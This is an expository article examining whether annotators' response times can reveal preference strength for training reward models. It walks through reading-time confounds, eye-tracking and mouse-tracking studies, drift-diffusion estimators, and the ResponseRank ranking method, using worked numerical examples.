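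The answer would probably depend on the comparison, since a search engine is more useful for checking a claim about food safety than for choosing between two poems. Liu and colleagues used tests that cover mathematics, coding and factual accuracy as well as general preferences. A higher score means that the labels trained a better reward model by the standards of those tests, but the annotators might still not stand by more of their choices.

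New information can change a preference without improving it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that influencing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which of its actions they preferred. For example, someone who thinks a robot has good balance might want it to take a short cut along a narrow ledge, while someone who doubts this might prefer the longer route. A false belief could change the choice just as easily as a true one. Similarly, an annotator might switch from B to A within seconds of hearing a food-safety inspector's advice, then switch back just as quickly after hearing from a confident friend who is wrong about chicken.

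## What the clock records when people compare two texts

People in a snack experiment recognise both snacks at a glance, so they can spend most of the response time choosing. An annotator has to read two answers first. Reading usually takes longer than choosing, and how long it takes depends on both the text and the reader. Reading and choosing can also overlap, because people may form a preference halfway through an answer.

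### Inside a 90-second judgment

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combines 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read 175 to 300 words per minute, and people reading English as a second language are slower.

Suppose the annotator with the chicken question now compares two longer answers of 110 words each. With an 18-word question, that makes 238 words, or one minute of reading at average speed. A response time of 90 seconds might then consist of these parts:

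| Activity | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Reading the question and both answers | 60 |
| Reading a message on the phone | 10 |
| Re-reading part of answer A | 12 |
| Weighing the two answers | 5 |
| Moving the mouse and clicking | 3 |

Weighing the answers takes up less than 6% of the 90-second response time. If the answers were closer in quality and weighing them took twice as long, the response time would rise only to 95 seconds. An annotator with the same preference who reads 175 words per minute would need 22 extra seconds for the first reading alone. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, the average times for a strong preference and a near-tie differed by 2.1 seconds, about the time it takes to read eight words.

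Subtracting the expected reading time is hard because people read at different speeds. At 300 words per minute, 238 words take 48 seconds, while at 175 they take 82. Measuring each annotator's usual speed would help, but a 5% error in a minute of reading is 3 seconds, which is still more than the time difference between the strong preference and the near-tie.

Random errors of this kind average out over thousands of comparisons, but systematic errors don't. If a chatbot writes longer answers about medicine than about cooking, annotators will seem to have weaker preferences about medicine because the answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* reports that response times in one feedback dataset were much more closely related to text length than to agreement among annotators.

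### Deciding before the end of the text

Subtracting a reading time also assumes that people read everything before they choose. If answer B opens by stating that nobody should ever refreeze chicken, the annotator may reject it and skip the rest. Stopping halfway through B saves about 14 seconds, nearly three times as long as the annotator in the example spent weighing the answers. A strong preference can therefore shorten a response time by cutting the reading short, but boredom can shorten it by the same amount.

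De Maeyer, Lesterhuis and Gijsen (2020) suggest in *Modelling eye-tracking data in comparative judgement* that people who compare argumentative texts make short visits to both texts to form a first impression and longer visits to one of them to understand it. The total duration of these visits therefore combines scanning with careful reading.

Eye-tracking also shows how selectively people read. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked 24 people's eye movements as they read and rated pairs of chatbot answers. On average, a reader's eyes rested on only about half of the words in an answer. Readers may have missed less than half of the content, because people often take in short or predictable words without looking directly at them.

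Readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, not from these 24 readers, so the result can't show whether people slow down over answers they personally dislike. The preferred answers were also longer, so someone could spend less time per word on them and still spend more time in total.

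### How annotators move between two answers

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents PreferRead, a dataset of how 300 people read chatbot answers before choosing between them. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of answers from an existing dataset and had three people judge each pair. Each participant received $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs.

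Participants revealed blurred text a little at a time by moving the mouse over it, so the software could record which words they uncovered, in what order and for how long. The prompt and the two answers together averaged 356 words, which would take about 90 seconds to read in full at the average reading speed Brysbaert estimated.

De Langis and colleagues counted a participant as re-reading if they left the prompt or an answer and later returned to it for at least a second. This happened in 54% of trials. Participants re-read their chosen answer in 38% of trials, the rejected answer in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, which suggests a final check before clicking.

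The researchers then compared the reading behaviour of annotators who agreed about a pair with that of annotators who disagreed.

| Behaviour | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common |
| Going back and forth between the answers | Less common | More common |
| Average number of moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Average reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
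| Average share of words read | 58% | 57% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. De Langis and colleagues interpret going back and forth, which they call looping, as a sign of indecision. It occurred in about 18% of cases.

Re-reading and looping both slow a response, but re-reading was associated with agreement and looping with disagreement. Suppose two annotators each take 100 seconds. One rereads answer A before choosing, while the other moves from A to B and back again, unable to decide. The first is probably surer of the choice, but response time alone can't distinguish them.

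The differences were small. The gap of 0.14 moves is about a seventh of a standard deviation. Annotators who disagreed read about 7% more slowly, which would add at most 6 seconds over two answers of average length. The comparison of averages also counts some annotators' reading times in both groups, because when three annotators split two to one, each member of the majority belongs to one pair that agrees and one that disagrees. This blurs the difference between the groups and makes the significance tests less reliable.

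Re-reading was no more common when the two answers were similar in meaning. This seems to be evidence against the idea that people re-read mainly when a choice is close, although two answers could share nearly all their words and still differ greatly in quality, for example if one says refrozen chicken is safe and the other says it is unsafe.

Participants skipped more words in the answers they rejected than in those they chose (21.7 against 15.6 on average), mostly towards the end. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it. People could also be rejecting some answers because they never reach the best part. Annotators who agreed read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed, so partial reading did not visibly reduce agreement. However, two annotators who stop halfway can agree and still miss a dangerous error in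 the last sentence.

The interface may have changed how people read. In a pilot study with 68 responses, seven people complained that the mouse tracking slowed them down. Readers had to uncover an earlier passage again to return to it, so people may re-read more often when the text is clearly visible. De Langis and colleagues accept that their findings apply to this particular set-up.

### From 4 seconds to 7 minutes

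Logged times from ordinary interfaces vary widely between tasks. In Burleigh (2026), *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, experts decided whether high-school students in a conversation with a chatbot had shown that they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts made each of 2,100 decisions. The median time was 4.1 seconds, and the longest was over 24 hours, presumably because someone left the page open.

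At average speed, a person reads about 16 words in 4.1 seconds, so the experts can hardly have read whole conversations. They may already have read a conversation to judge it on another criterion. They may also have learned what to look for, since the dataset contained 300 conversations about each of only four problems. Their speed doesn't seem to have made them careless. All three agreed on 90% of decisions, compared with about 44% if they had answered at random with the same proportion of positive and negative judgments.

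The readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* were much slower, with a median of 5.2 minutes per pair of short stories. Individual readers' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. Each recorded time included reading about 900 words and making six separate judgments, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on their overall preference.

The fastest reader would have needed to read about 500 words per minute to finish both stories in 108 seconds, with no time left for the judgments. Brysbaert quotes the psychologist Miles Tinker's view that this is "very fast reading" even for easy material, so this person probably skimmed. The researchers kept the ratings because the reader had professional experience and a steady pace, and because removing them changed the overall results by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, similar to the effect of removing some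 of the slower readers.

That check is weak, because it could easily miss someone who clicked at random. The seven readers preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, and removing a reader who had split their choices evenly would have changed this figure by less than one percentage point. The fast reader's choices are better evidence of attention. In one set of 20 pairs, this reader judged GPT-5's story more empathetic than GPT-4o's 17 times, although the stories appeared in random order and without the models' names. Random clicking would rarely produce this result, but skimming for a familiar style might.

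Even a plain choice can take longer than this when the texts are difficult. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to rank two long answers to a deliberately challenging question. When they also had to mark passages they liked or disliked, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. The researchers attribute the small difference to the fact that ranking already required careful reading and some reasoning about what made one answer better. Most of the 7 minutes therefore probably went to work that any careful comparison of these answers would require, but the total doesn't show how the annotators divided their time between reading the answers and weighing them.

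### Cleaning raw times

A single 24-hour response can ruin an analysis. Added to 999 responses of about 4 seconds, it would raise the average to about 90 seconds and the standard deviation to about 2,700 seconds. With a standard deviation that large, the difference between a 2-second response and a 10-second one would look negligible.

Burleigh dealt with this problem, and with differences in the experts' usual speeds, in three steps:

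1. Cap each expert's times at that expert's own 95th percentile, so that the longest 5% no longer count as longer than this value.
2. Express each time as a number of standard deviations above or below the expert's own average.
3. Take the median of the three experts' values for each decision.

The second step matters because the experts' median times ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. A 5-second response is two standard deviations slower than average for an expert who averages 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, but one standard deviation faster than average for an expert who averages 7 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.

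After this cleaning, the experts split more often on slower decisions. The correlation between time and disagreement was 0.32, and split decisions took 0.93 standard deviations longer than unanimous ones. If the times in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about 31% of the slowest tenth of decisions would be split, compared with 10% of all decisions, so most slow decisions would still be unanimous. These figures use three people's times per decision, and one person's time would be less informative.

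Text length may explain part of the link. Burleigh warns that longer conversations could both slow the experts down and lower a language model's confidence, which would make the two seem directly related. Longer conversations might also give experts more to disagree about. None of the three cleaning steps adjusts for length.

Other researchers have used different rules for excluding times. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* left out times more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the data). De Langis and colleagues applied their limits to individual words, discarding any visit to a word that was shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than 4 seconds. That rule can remove a pause over one word without discarding the whole judgment.

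No rule based on duration alone can distinguish a long break from long deliberation. In the invented example, most cut-offs would not exclude the 10 seconds spent on the phone, because the total of 90 seconds is unremarkable. Standardising each annotator's times removes differences in reading speed but also differences in caution, so an annotator who weighs every pair at length becomes indistinguishable from a slow reader.

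### What to record besides the total

Researchers can resolve some of these ambiguities by recording more than the start and end of a judgment.

| Record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Length of the prompt and of each answer | Slow choices and long texts |
| When the annotator leaves the page and returns | Deliberation and interruptions |
| When the annotator first and last reads each answer | Final checks, looping and answers left unread |
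| Time of every click, including changed choices and extra questions | Choosing and filling in the rest of the form |

A browser can detect that an annotator has switched to another tab, but not that they are looking at a phone. To learn when someone reads each answer, researchers need eye-tracking equipment or an interface that reveals the text in parts, though such an interface may change how people read. De Langis and colleagues also warn that mouse movements could reveal participants' identities.

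In the invented example, a full record would show that the annotator clicked 8 seconds after last looking at answer A. Those 8 seconds would be closer to a decision time than the original 90, but the annotator might have favoured A since reading the first sentence of B. Starting the clock only after the annotator has read both answers would have the same drawback. In Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' procedure, people rated each answer separately before choosing between them, so someone who had just rated one much higher would have little left to decide.

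## Estimating preference strength from choices and times

Since 2024, several research groups have published methods for estimating preference strength from choices and response times. These methods mainly use the basic drift-diffusion model and usually assume that the response times already exclude non-decision time.

### Average choice divided by average time

Let Y be +1 when the annotator picks A and −1 when the annotator picks B, and let T be the decision time. The model's two formulas then give a simple identity:

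v / b = (average of Y) / (average of T)

With v = 1 and b = 1, for example, the average of Y is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and the average decision time is also 0.76, so the ratio is 1.

The identity is useful because, once one option is clearly better, a still stronger preference barely changes the choices but keeps shortening the decision times. If the annotator picks A in all fifty judgments of a pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite difference in score. But the ratio stays finite, at 2.1 if the decisions took 0.48 units of time on average and 4 if they took 0.25.

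A researcher has to average the choices and the times separately before dividing. Dividing each choice by its own time and then averaging the results gives 1.68 when v = 1, because a few very short times produce very large quotients. The error isn't a constant factor, since the same method gives 2.93 when v = 2. Using the identity therefore requires repeated judgments of the same pair.

### Finding someone's favourite in limited time

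*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* applies the identity to a program that chooses which questions to ask a person. The program has a fixed amount of the person's time to identify their favourite option. It describes each option by a list of features and assumes its value is a weighted sum of them.

The program divides the average choice by the average decision time for every pair the person has judged. It then uses ordinary linear regression to fit feature weights to all these ratios, so answers about one pair also help predict others. The program drops the options with the lowest estimated values and spends the remaining time on the rest.

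A program that uses only choices could get more information by asking mostly about close pairs, where people's choices still vary. But the close pairs aren't known in advance, and people take longest to choose between them, so fewer questions fit in the available time.

The researchers tested their method on simulated answers. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person in three food experiments, then used the model to simulate that person's answers. In one experiment, 42 people chose between gambles on food. In another, 31 people compared snacks with a fixed reference snack, and in the third, 39 people chose between two snacks. The program named the wrong favourite less often when it used response times as well as choices. Because the simulated answers followed the model exactly, the test shows how much response times would help if real people also followed it exactly.

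### Where times help most

The size of the benefit depends on how strong the preference is. Suppose the boundary is known to be 1 and a researcher wants to estimate a single drift from many responses. Sawarni and colleagues derive the asymptotic variance of two estimators, which is the variance of the estimate multiplied by the number of responses, once that number is large. In this simple case their formulas become:

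Choices alone: cosh²(v)

Choices and times: v / tanh(v)

The function cosh(v) is the average of exp(v) and exp(−v), so it grows exponentially.

| Drift (v) | Variance from choices alone | Variance from choices and times | Choices needed to match one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 101 | 3.0 | 34 |

With 1,000 responses and a drift of 3, the standard error is 0.32 from choices alone and 0.055 with times.

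The second formula follows from how the evidence adds up. With b = 1, the total evidence at the moment of choice equals Y. Drift contributes v × T of that total, and noise contributes the rest. Noise builds up only over time T, so quick decisions contain little of it, and a researcher who knows T can estimate v precisely.

Even if the model is exactly right, response times add almost nothing when two options are nearly tied. Decision time depends on how strong the preference is but not on which option it favours, and a weak preference barely changes it. The mean is 1.00 when v = 0 and 0.997 when v = 0.1.

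### Learning from one response per pair

Sawarni and colleagues adapted the idea to reward models, where each pair usually gets a single response. They train a model to predict r, the difference in value between the two options, which plays the part of the drift. With b = 1, the identity means that r multiplied by the average decision time equals the average choice. An obvious way to train the model is to minimise the average of this quantity, which they call the naive loss:

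(Y − r × t)²

Here t is the average decision time for that pair, as predicted by another model trained on all the recorded times. The prediction replaces the repeated judgments that the identity would otherwise require.

The weakness is that any error in t directly affects r. Suppose the true drift is 2, so the average choice is 0.964 and the true average time is 0.482. If the second model predicts 0.40, the naive loss is lowest at r = 0.964 / 0.40 = 2.41, so a 17% error in the time produces a 20% error in the preference. Predicting times is also harder than it may seem, because the average time is a curved function of the drift even when the value is a simple weighted sum.

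Sawarni and colleagues therefore add a correction:

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Each part has a separate job:

- Y is the recorded choice.
- r × t is the average choice that the reward model predicts.
- T − t is the difference between the recorded time and the predicted time.
- r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, which a developer can get from the choices alone.

If the predicted times are too short, T − t is positive on average, and the correction removes roughly the amount by which the naive loss would have overestimated r. In the example, T − t averages 0.082. If the first estimate, r₀, equals the true value of 2, the corrected answer is (0.964 − 0.082 × 2) / 0.40 = 2. If r₀ is 1.6, the corrected answer is 2.08. An error of 17% in the time and 20% in the first estimate therefore leaves an error of 4%, because the two errors are multiplied together. Statisticians call a loss with this property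 Neyman-orthogonal.

The correction also shows how a single response affects the estimate. For a pair with v = 1, if t and r₀ are both correct, a choice of A after 0.25 units of time gives an estimated drift of 1.98. The estimate falls to 1.00 if the choice takes 1 unit and to −0.31 if it takes 2, so a slow enough choice of A slightly favors the other option. These estimates average out to the correct drift over many responses, but each one alone is very noisy.

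Sawarni and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment, using values that were weighted sums of features, values from randomly generated neural networks, and Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images made from text prompts. The corrected loss gave the most accurate estimates of r in all three, but the researchers simulated all the response times. For Pick-a-Pic, they also simulated the choices, treating an existing scoring model's scores as the images' true values.

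Another experiment, also with simulated responses, compared the losses at different boundaries. It measured the squared error in r and regret, which is the value lost by picking whichever option the trained model scores higher.

| Boundary | Measure | Choices alone | Naive loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Squared error | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | Regret | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
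| 2.5 | Squared error | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| 2.5 | Regret | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

At the higher boundary, the corrected loss halved the squared error but lowered regret by only 18%. Most of the drop in regret came from using response times at all, since the naive loss did nearly as well. A model can misestimate how much better an option is and still pick the right one, so more accurate estimates of preference strength improve decisions less than they reduce squared error.

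### When annotators disagree

Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone who judges a pair has the same preference. But real annotators differ, and pooling their choices can hide how strongly each side feels.

Suppose every annotator has a boundary of 1, and 60% mildly prefer A, with a drift of +1, while 40% strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. A wins about 54% of the choices, but the average drift is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which favours B. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the choices would give A a small lead however many annotators took part.

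Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't help, because times are always positive and the ratio therefore always favours whichever option is chosen more often. Over the whole group, the average of Y is 0.07 and the average time is 0.65, so the ratio is +0.11.

The pattern of response times contains the missing information. Among the very fastest choices, B leads by almost two to one, while the slowest choices are mostly for A. Neither option stays ahead throughout the running count from fastest to slowest, so the condition that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues place on that count would leave the answer open. The drift-diffusion model can give a definite answer because it rests on stronger assumptions.

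*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) presents a general method for estimating preferences from choices and response times. For the drift-diffusion model, its estimates converge at a rate of 1/n for n data points when the boundary is known. Echenique and colleagues (2026) extend this work to anonymous annotators who differ in their preferences, share an unknown boundary and may each contribute only one choice.

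Their method multiplies each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the decision time, and then averages the results. They prove that only one smooth weighting function gives the correct average drift for every possible mixture of preferences. The table shows this function's values for a boundary of 1. The response times use the earlier example, in which one unit of time is 4 seconds and reading and clicking take 5 seconds.

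| Decision time | Response time | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 seconds | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 7 seconds | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 8 seconds | 0.39 |
| 1 | 9 seconds | 0.16 |
| 2 | 13 seconds | 0.004 |

The 8-second click on A would therefore count as 0.39 of a vote. A 6-second click would count almost eight times as much, and a 13-second click would hardly count.

In the example with the divided annotators, the 54% who pick A have an average weight of about 1.3, and the 46% who pick B have an average weight of about 2.0. Per 100 annotators, this gives A about 71 weighted votes and B about 91. Subtracting B's total from A's and dividing by 100 gives −0.2, the correct average drift.

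The method needs to know the boundary, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest responses. A decision can be very quick only if the noise carries the total to a limit almost at once, and how rarely this happens depends mainly on how far away the limit is. To measure the rarity, they average exp(−λT) over all responses, where λ is a large number. This average, L(λ), is close to zero for slow responses, so it mostly reflects the fast ones. They then compare it at two values of λ:

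Estimated boundary = (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

When annotators have no preference and the true boundary is 1, setting λ to 50 estimates the boundary as 1.00. A simpler formula that uses only one value of λ gives 0.93.

In simulations, the error of the Bradley–Terry model stopped shrinking as Echenique and colleagues added more responses, while the error of their own method continued to fall. They also tested the method on choices and response times from an earlier experiment, in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay of one day to a year. They wanted to estimate how much money and delay mattered to participants on average, without using anyone's identity.

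They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. With 5,000 responses, their method reached about 0.998 (an error of about 4 degrees), while the Bradley–Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6.5 degrees). The estimate from choices alone was therefore already close.

The target was also an indirect measure of the average preference, because Echenique and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaged the results. Such a fit measures drift multiplied by boundary, so cautious people may have counted for more in the target than hasty people with the same preferences. The test does show that recorded times helped predict what separate choice data from each person would have revealed. Echenique and colleagues say that it doesn't establish that people follow the drift-diffusion model.

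### Adapting to a new person

Response times may also help a model learn someone's preferences from a few examples. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) gave a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, several of a person's choices and asked it to predict another. It had to infer the person's preferences from the examples, without further training.

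They first used simulated people. Adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, for people like those in the training data. They then used recorded choices and response times from the same 42 people who had chosen between food gambles. With 16 examples per prediction, adding times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for unfamiliar people and from 67.5% to 71.0% for familiar ones. This is some of the better evidence that real response times help, although the sample was small and the participants were not comparing texts.

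Sun and colleagues also argue that adapting to new people from choices alone is impossible, even with unlimited data, but their proof covers only a simplified transformer that applies one fixed linear transformation to a summary of the examples. Ordinary logistic regression could learn one person's weights, up to a common scale, from enough choices, so the limit is in that transformer rather than in choices. Their remedy relies on averaging the choices and response times of many people who share the same preferences and judge the same pairs.

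### A hasty annotator looks like a passionate one

All these methods become unreliable if annotators differ in caution. The identity gives the ratio v / b, so halving the boundary b has the same effect on it as doubling the drift v.

| Annotator | Drift | Boundary | Picks A | Mean decision time | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Passionate | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
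| Hasty | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 2 |

The hasty annotator prefers A no more strongly than the ordinary one and picks it less consistently, but the ratio gives the hasty and passionate annotators the same estimated preference strength.

Caution varies between people. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* fitted the model to each person and found boundaries ranging from 0.72 for the least cautious person to 2.47 for the most cautious in the gambling experiment, and from 0.75 to 2.19 in the experiment with pairs of snacks. This variation did no harm in the paper's tests because they estimated each person's preferences separately, a protection that a reward model lacks when it pools annotators.

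Echenique and colleagues point out that assuming a common boundary is equivalent to an assumption the Bradley–Terry model already makes when it pools annotators. But when the assumption fails, a method based on choices, which measures b × v, makes hasty people's preferences look weaker than they are, while the ratio, which measures v / b, makes them look stronger.

Their weighting is even more sensitive to haste than the ratio is. Suppose everyone feels equally strongly. 60% of annotators are careful, with a drift of +1 and a boundary of 1, and the other 40% are hasty, with a drift of −1 and a boundary of 0.5. The true average drift is +0.2, and A wins 64% of the choices, so choices alone would favour the right answer. The table shows what the weighting would produce.

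| Boundary used for the weights | Careful group counts as | Hasty group counts as | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |
| 1 for everyone | +1 | −3.1 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 for everyone | +0.12 | −1 | −0.33 |

With either shared boundary, the estimate favours B, so adding response times has made the result worse.

Echenique and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove that when boundaries differ, a simple version of their boundary estimate moves towards the lowest one in the group as the data grow. In the example, that is 0.5, the last row of the table. A few very hasty annotators can therefore set the estimated boundary for everyone. The estimate depends on the fastest responses, which in a real dataset may come from people who clicked without reading.

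They reply that the estimate will be approximately right if the boundaries lie within a narrow range. They add that if caution varies with something the developer can observe, such as the type of task, the interface or the pool of annotators, the developer can estimate a separate boundary for each group. Separate estimates would help if medical questions made everyone more careful, but not if two people in the same pool, doing the same task, differed in how much they cared about the work.

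With many responses from each annotator, a developer can separate drift from caution by multiplying b × v by v / b, which leaves v². *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports that an estimator based on this calculation performed less consistently than the simple ratio in simulations. But each simulation involved only one person, so there were no differences in caution to correct. The calculation also requires a record of who made each choice, which the method for anonymous annotators was meant to make unnecessary.

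### Reading time left in the data

The other fragile assumption is that researchers can remove the non-decision time or safely ignore it. If every recorded time includes an extra delay d, the ratio becomes the average choice divided by T's average plus d. In the chicken question example, 5 seconds of reading and clicking is 1.25 units. With that delay included, drifts of 1, 2 and 4 give estimates of 0.38, 0.56 and 0.67. No estimate could exceed 0.8, so strong preferences again become hard to tell apart.

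A constant delay at least keeps the estimates in the right order. The program that looked for people's favourite foods only had to find the best option, which may be why it did about as well with full response times as with decision times. The delays in that research were also short, averaging between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds.

Differences in text length can reverse the order of the estimates. If a pair with a drift of 2 takes 10 seconds to read and click, its estimate falls to 0.32. A pair with a drift of 1 that takes 5 seconds to read and click has an estimate of 0.38, so the stronger preference looks weaker.

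Sawarni and colleagues argue that such errors have only a second-order effect on their corrected loss, meaning that halving a small error in the non-decision time should cut the resulting bias to about a quarter. This appears to be a mistake. With a drift of 1, an unremoved delay of 0.1 units lowers the estimate by 12%, and a delay of 0.05 lowers it by 6%, so halving the error only halves the bias. The correction compares the recorded time with the predicted time, so it can't detect any extra delay that both include.

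Echenique and colleagues' weighting requires even more accurate times, because the weights rise steeply for fast choices. If the true decision time is 0.3 units and a researcher subtracts 0.4 seconds too much, the weight rises from 2.3 to 4. Echenique and colleagues show that a delay left in the recorded times also makes their boundary estimate grow without limit as λ increases. They solve this for a constant delay by comparing L(λ) at three values of λ instead of two, which lets them estimate both the delay and the boundary. They then discard any choice whose corrected time is too close to zero. But in their test on choices about money, they used the recorded times without this adjustment.

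They leave it to future work to handle delays that vary from one response to another. For long chatbot answers, they suggest including difficulty in the drift by adding a feature for it to the weighted sum, but a feature in that sum pushes choices towards one answer or the other. It could represent a dislike of long answers, but an annotator who reads two long answers takes more time without necessarily favouring either.

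### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

Adding up preference strengths assumes that a drift of 2 means the same thing for everyone. Echenique and colleagues present this comparability as an advantage. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The problem becomes easier if strengths can be compared between people, because a planner can choose the option with the highest average utility. Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate these strengths. They cite a proof that a method that uses only choices can, in the worst case, fall far short of the best average utility, and they show that their own method eventually reaches it if the model holds.

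But the model measures drift relative to noise, and it sets the noise to 1 for everyone. If one person has twice the drift, boundary and noise of another, the two will make the same choices in the same times, so the method would record equal preferences even though one drift is double the other.

A high drift could also reflect knowledge rather than strength of feeling. A food-safety inspector sees at once that answer A is right, so the evidence builds up steadily and the drift is high. A parent who cares far more about the answer but knows less about chicken may go back and forth and show a low drift. The weighting would give the inspector more influence. That might be welcome for a question of fact, but the result would not measure how much people care on average.

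Even with perfect measurements, a developer would have to decide whether a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones. In the example of the divided annotators, counting each person once favours A, while adding up strengths favours B. Response times can't show which rule is fairer. *ResponseRank* compares each annotator's times only with that person's other times, which avoids some comparisons between people.

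## A test of response times on real language-model feedback

Researchers have tested the drift-diffusion estimators mainly on simulated answers and on choices between foods or sums of money. *ResponseRank* also describes a test on people's comparisons of chatbot answers, using their actual response times. Its method uses no decision model, only the order of each annotator's response times.

### Turning response times into a ranking

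The method has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator.
2. Sort each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, treating faster choices as stronger preferences.
3. Add an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the end of each list.
4. Train the reward model so that its scores reproduce the order of each list as closely as possible.

A comparison's score is the value the reward model gives the chosen option minus the value it gives the rejected one. If the score is below 0, the model has given the rejected option the higher value. The comparison then ranks below the anchor, so training pushes its score up. The model therefore learns which options people chose from the anchor, and how strong their preferences were from the order above it.

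The researchers illustrate this with four comparisons from a single group.

| Comparison | Option chosen | Response time | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
| 2 | First | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 | Second | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| 4 | Second | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | | | 0 |

Comparisons 2 and 3 took equally long, so their response times give no basis for ranking one above the other. The example ranks them anyway, but in practice the researchers put tied comparisons in separate lists.

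Training uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It fills the places in a list from the top. A comparison with score s takes the next place with this probability:

P(next place) = exp(s) / (sum of exp(score) for everything not yet placed, including the anchor)

With the scores in the table, comparison 1 has a 41% chance of taking first place. The whole ranking has a probability of only 4.3%, because five items can appear in 120 orders. Swapping the scores of comparisons 1 and 4 would lower that probability to 0.7%. Both sets of scores would fit equally well under the Bradley–Terry model, because they favour the chosen options by the same four amounts.

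If a list contains only one comparison and the anchor, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can train on a mix of comparisons with and without recorded times.

### Why order needs weaker assumptions

The drift-diffusion estimators require a known or estimated boundary and response times with the non-decision time removed. Ranking requires only that, within a group, stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. If one annotator takes twice as long as another over everything, or always spends an extra 5 seconds clicking, the order of that annotator's comparisons stays the same. The method never compares times between annotators, so a hasty annotator's preferences don't look stronger than a careful one's. Long breaks also do limited damage, because a comparison that took 24 hours ranks last, just as it would if it had taken 10 minutes and all the others had been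 faster.

Anything that changes from one comparison to the next can still alter the order. An annotator may take longer over a clear preference between two long answers than over a near-tie between two short ones. Caution may also vary, for instance if the annotator is more careful with medical questions or tires towards the end of a session.

Even without these problems, chance would often put comparisons in the wrong order. Suppose the basic drift-diffusion model is exactly right, the boundary is 1 and reading time is constant. If an annotator judges one clear pair (v = 2) and one near-tie (v = 0.1), the clear pair gets the faster response only about 73% of the time.

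### Simulated annotators

The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices and response times. In each of 100 trials, they trained a small neural network on 50 comparisons between invented items and tested it on 200 others. They divided the comparisons into five groups, each representing an annotator, and multiplied each group's times by a random number to imitate differences in speed.

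The data were generated in three ways. In the noise-free version, the better item always won, and a fixed formula turned the difference in value into a response time. The noisy version added random variation to both the choices and the times. The third version used a drift-diffusion model. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which item was better.

| Training method | Noise-free | Noisy | Drift-diffusion |
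|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone (Bradley–Terry) | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| Ranking by time within groups | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Ranking by time across groups | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Ranking by shuffled times | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Converting times with a fixed formula | 64.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Ranking within groups matched the Bradley–Terry model's full-data performance with 61 to 83% of the comparisons. It also estimated preference strength better. In the noise-free version, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of value differences rose from 0.53 to 0.67. The benefit was smallest in the drift-diffusion version, where accuracy rose by 1.4 points and the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56.

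As a control, the researchers kept every choice but shuffled the response times. Accuracy fell about 9 points below the Bradley–Terry model's, so the gain from ranking must have come from information in the times. The control also shows that ranking by a meaningless signal can be worse than ignoring it.

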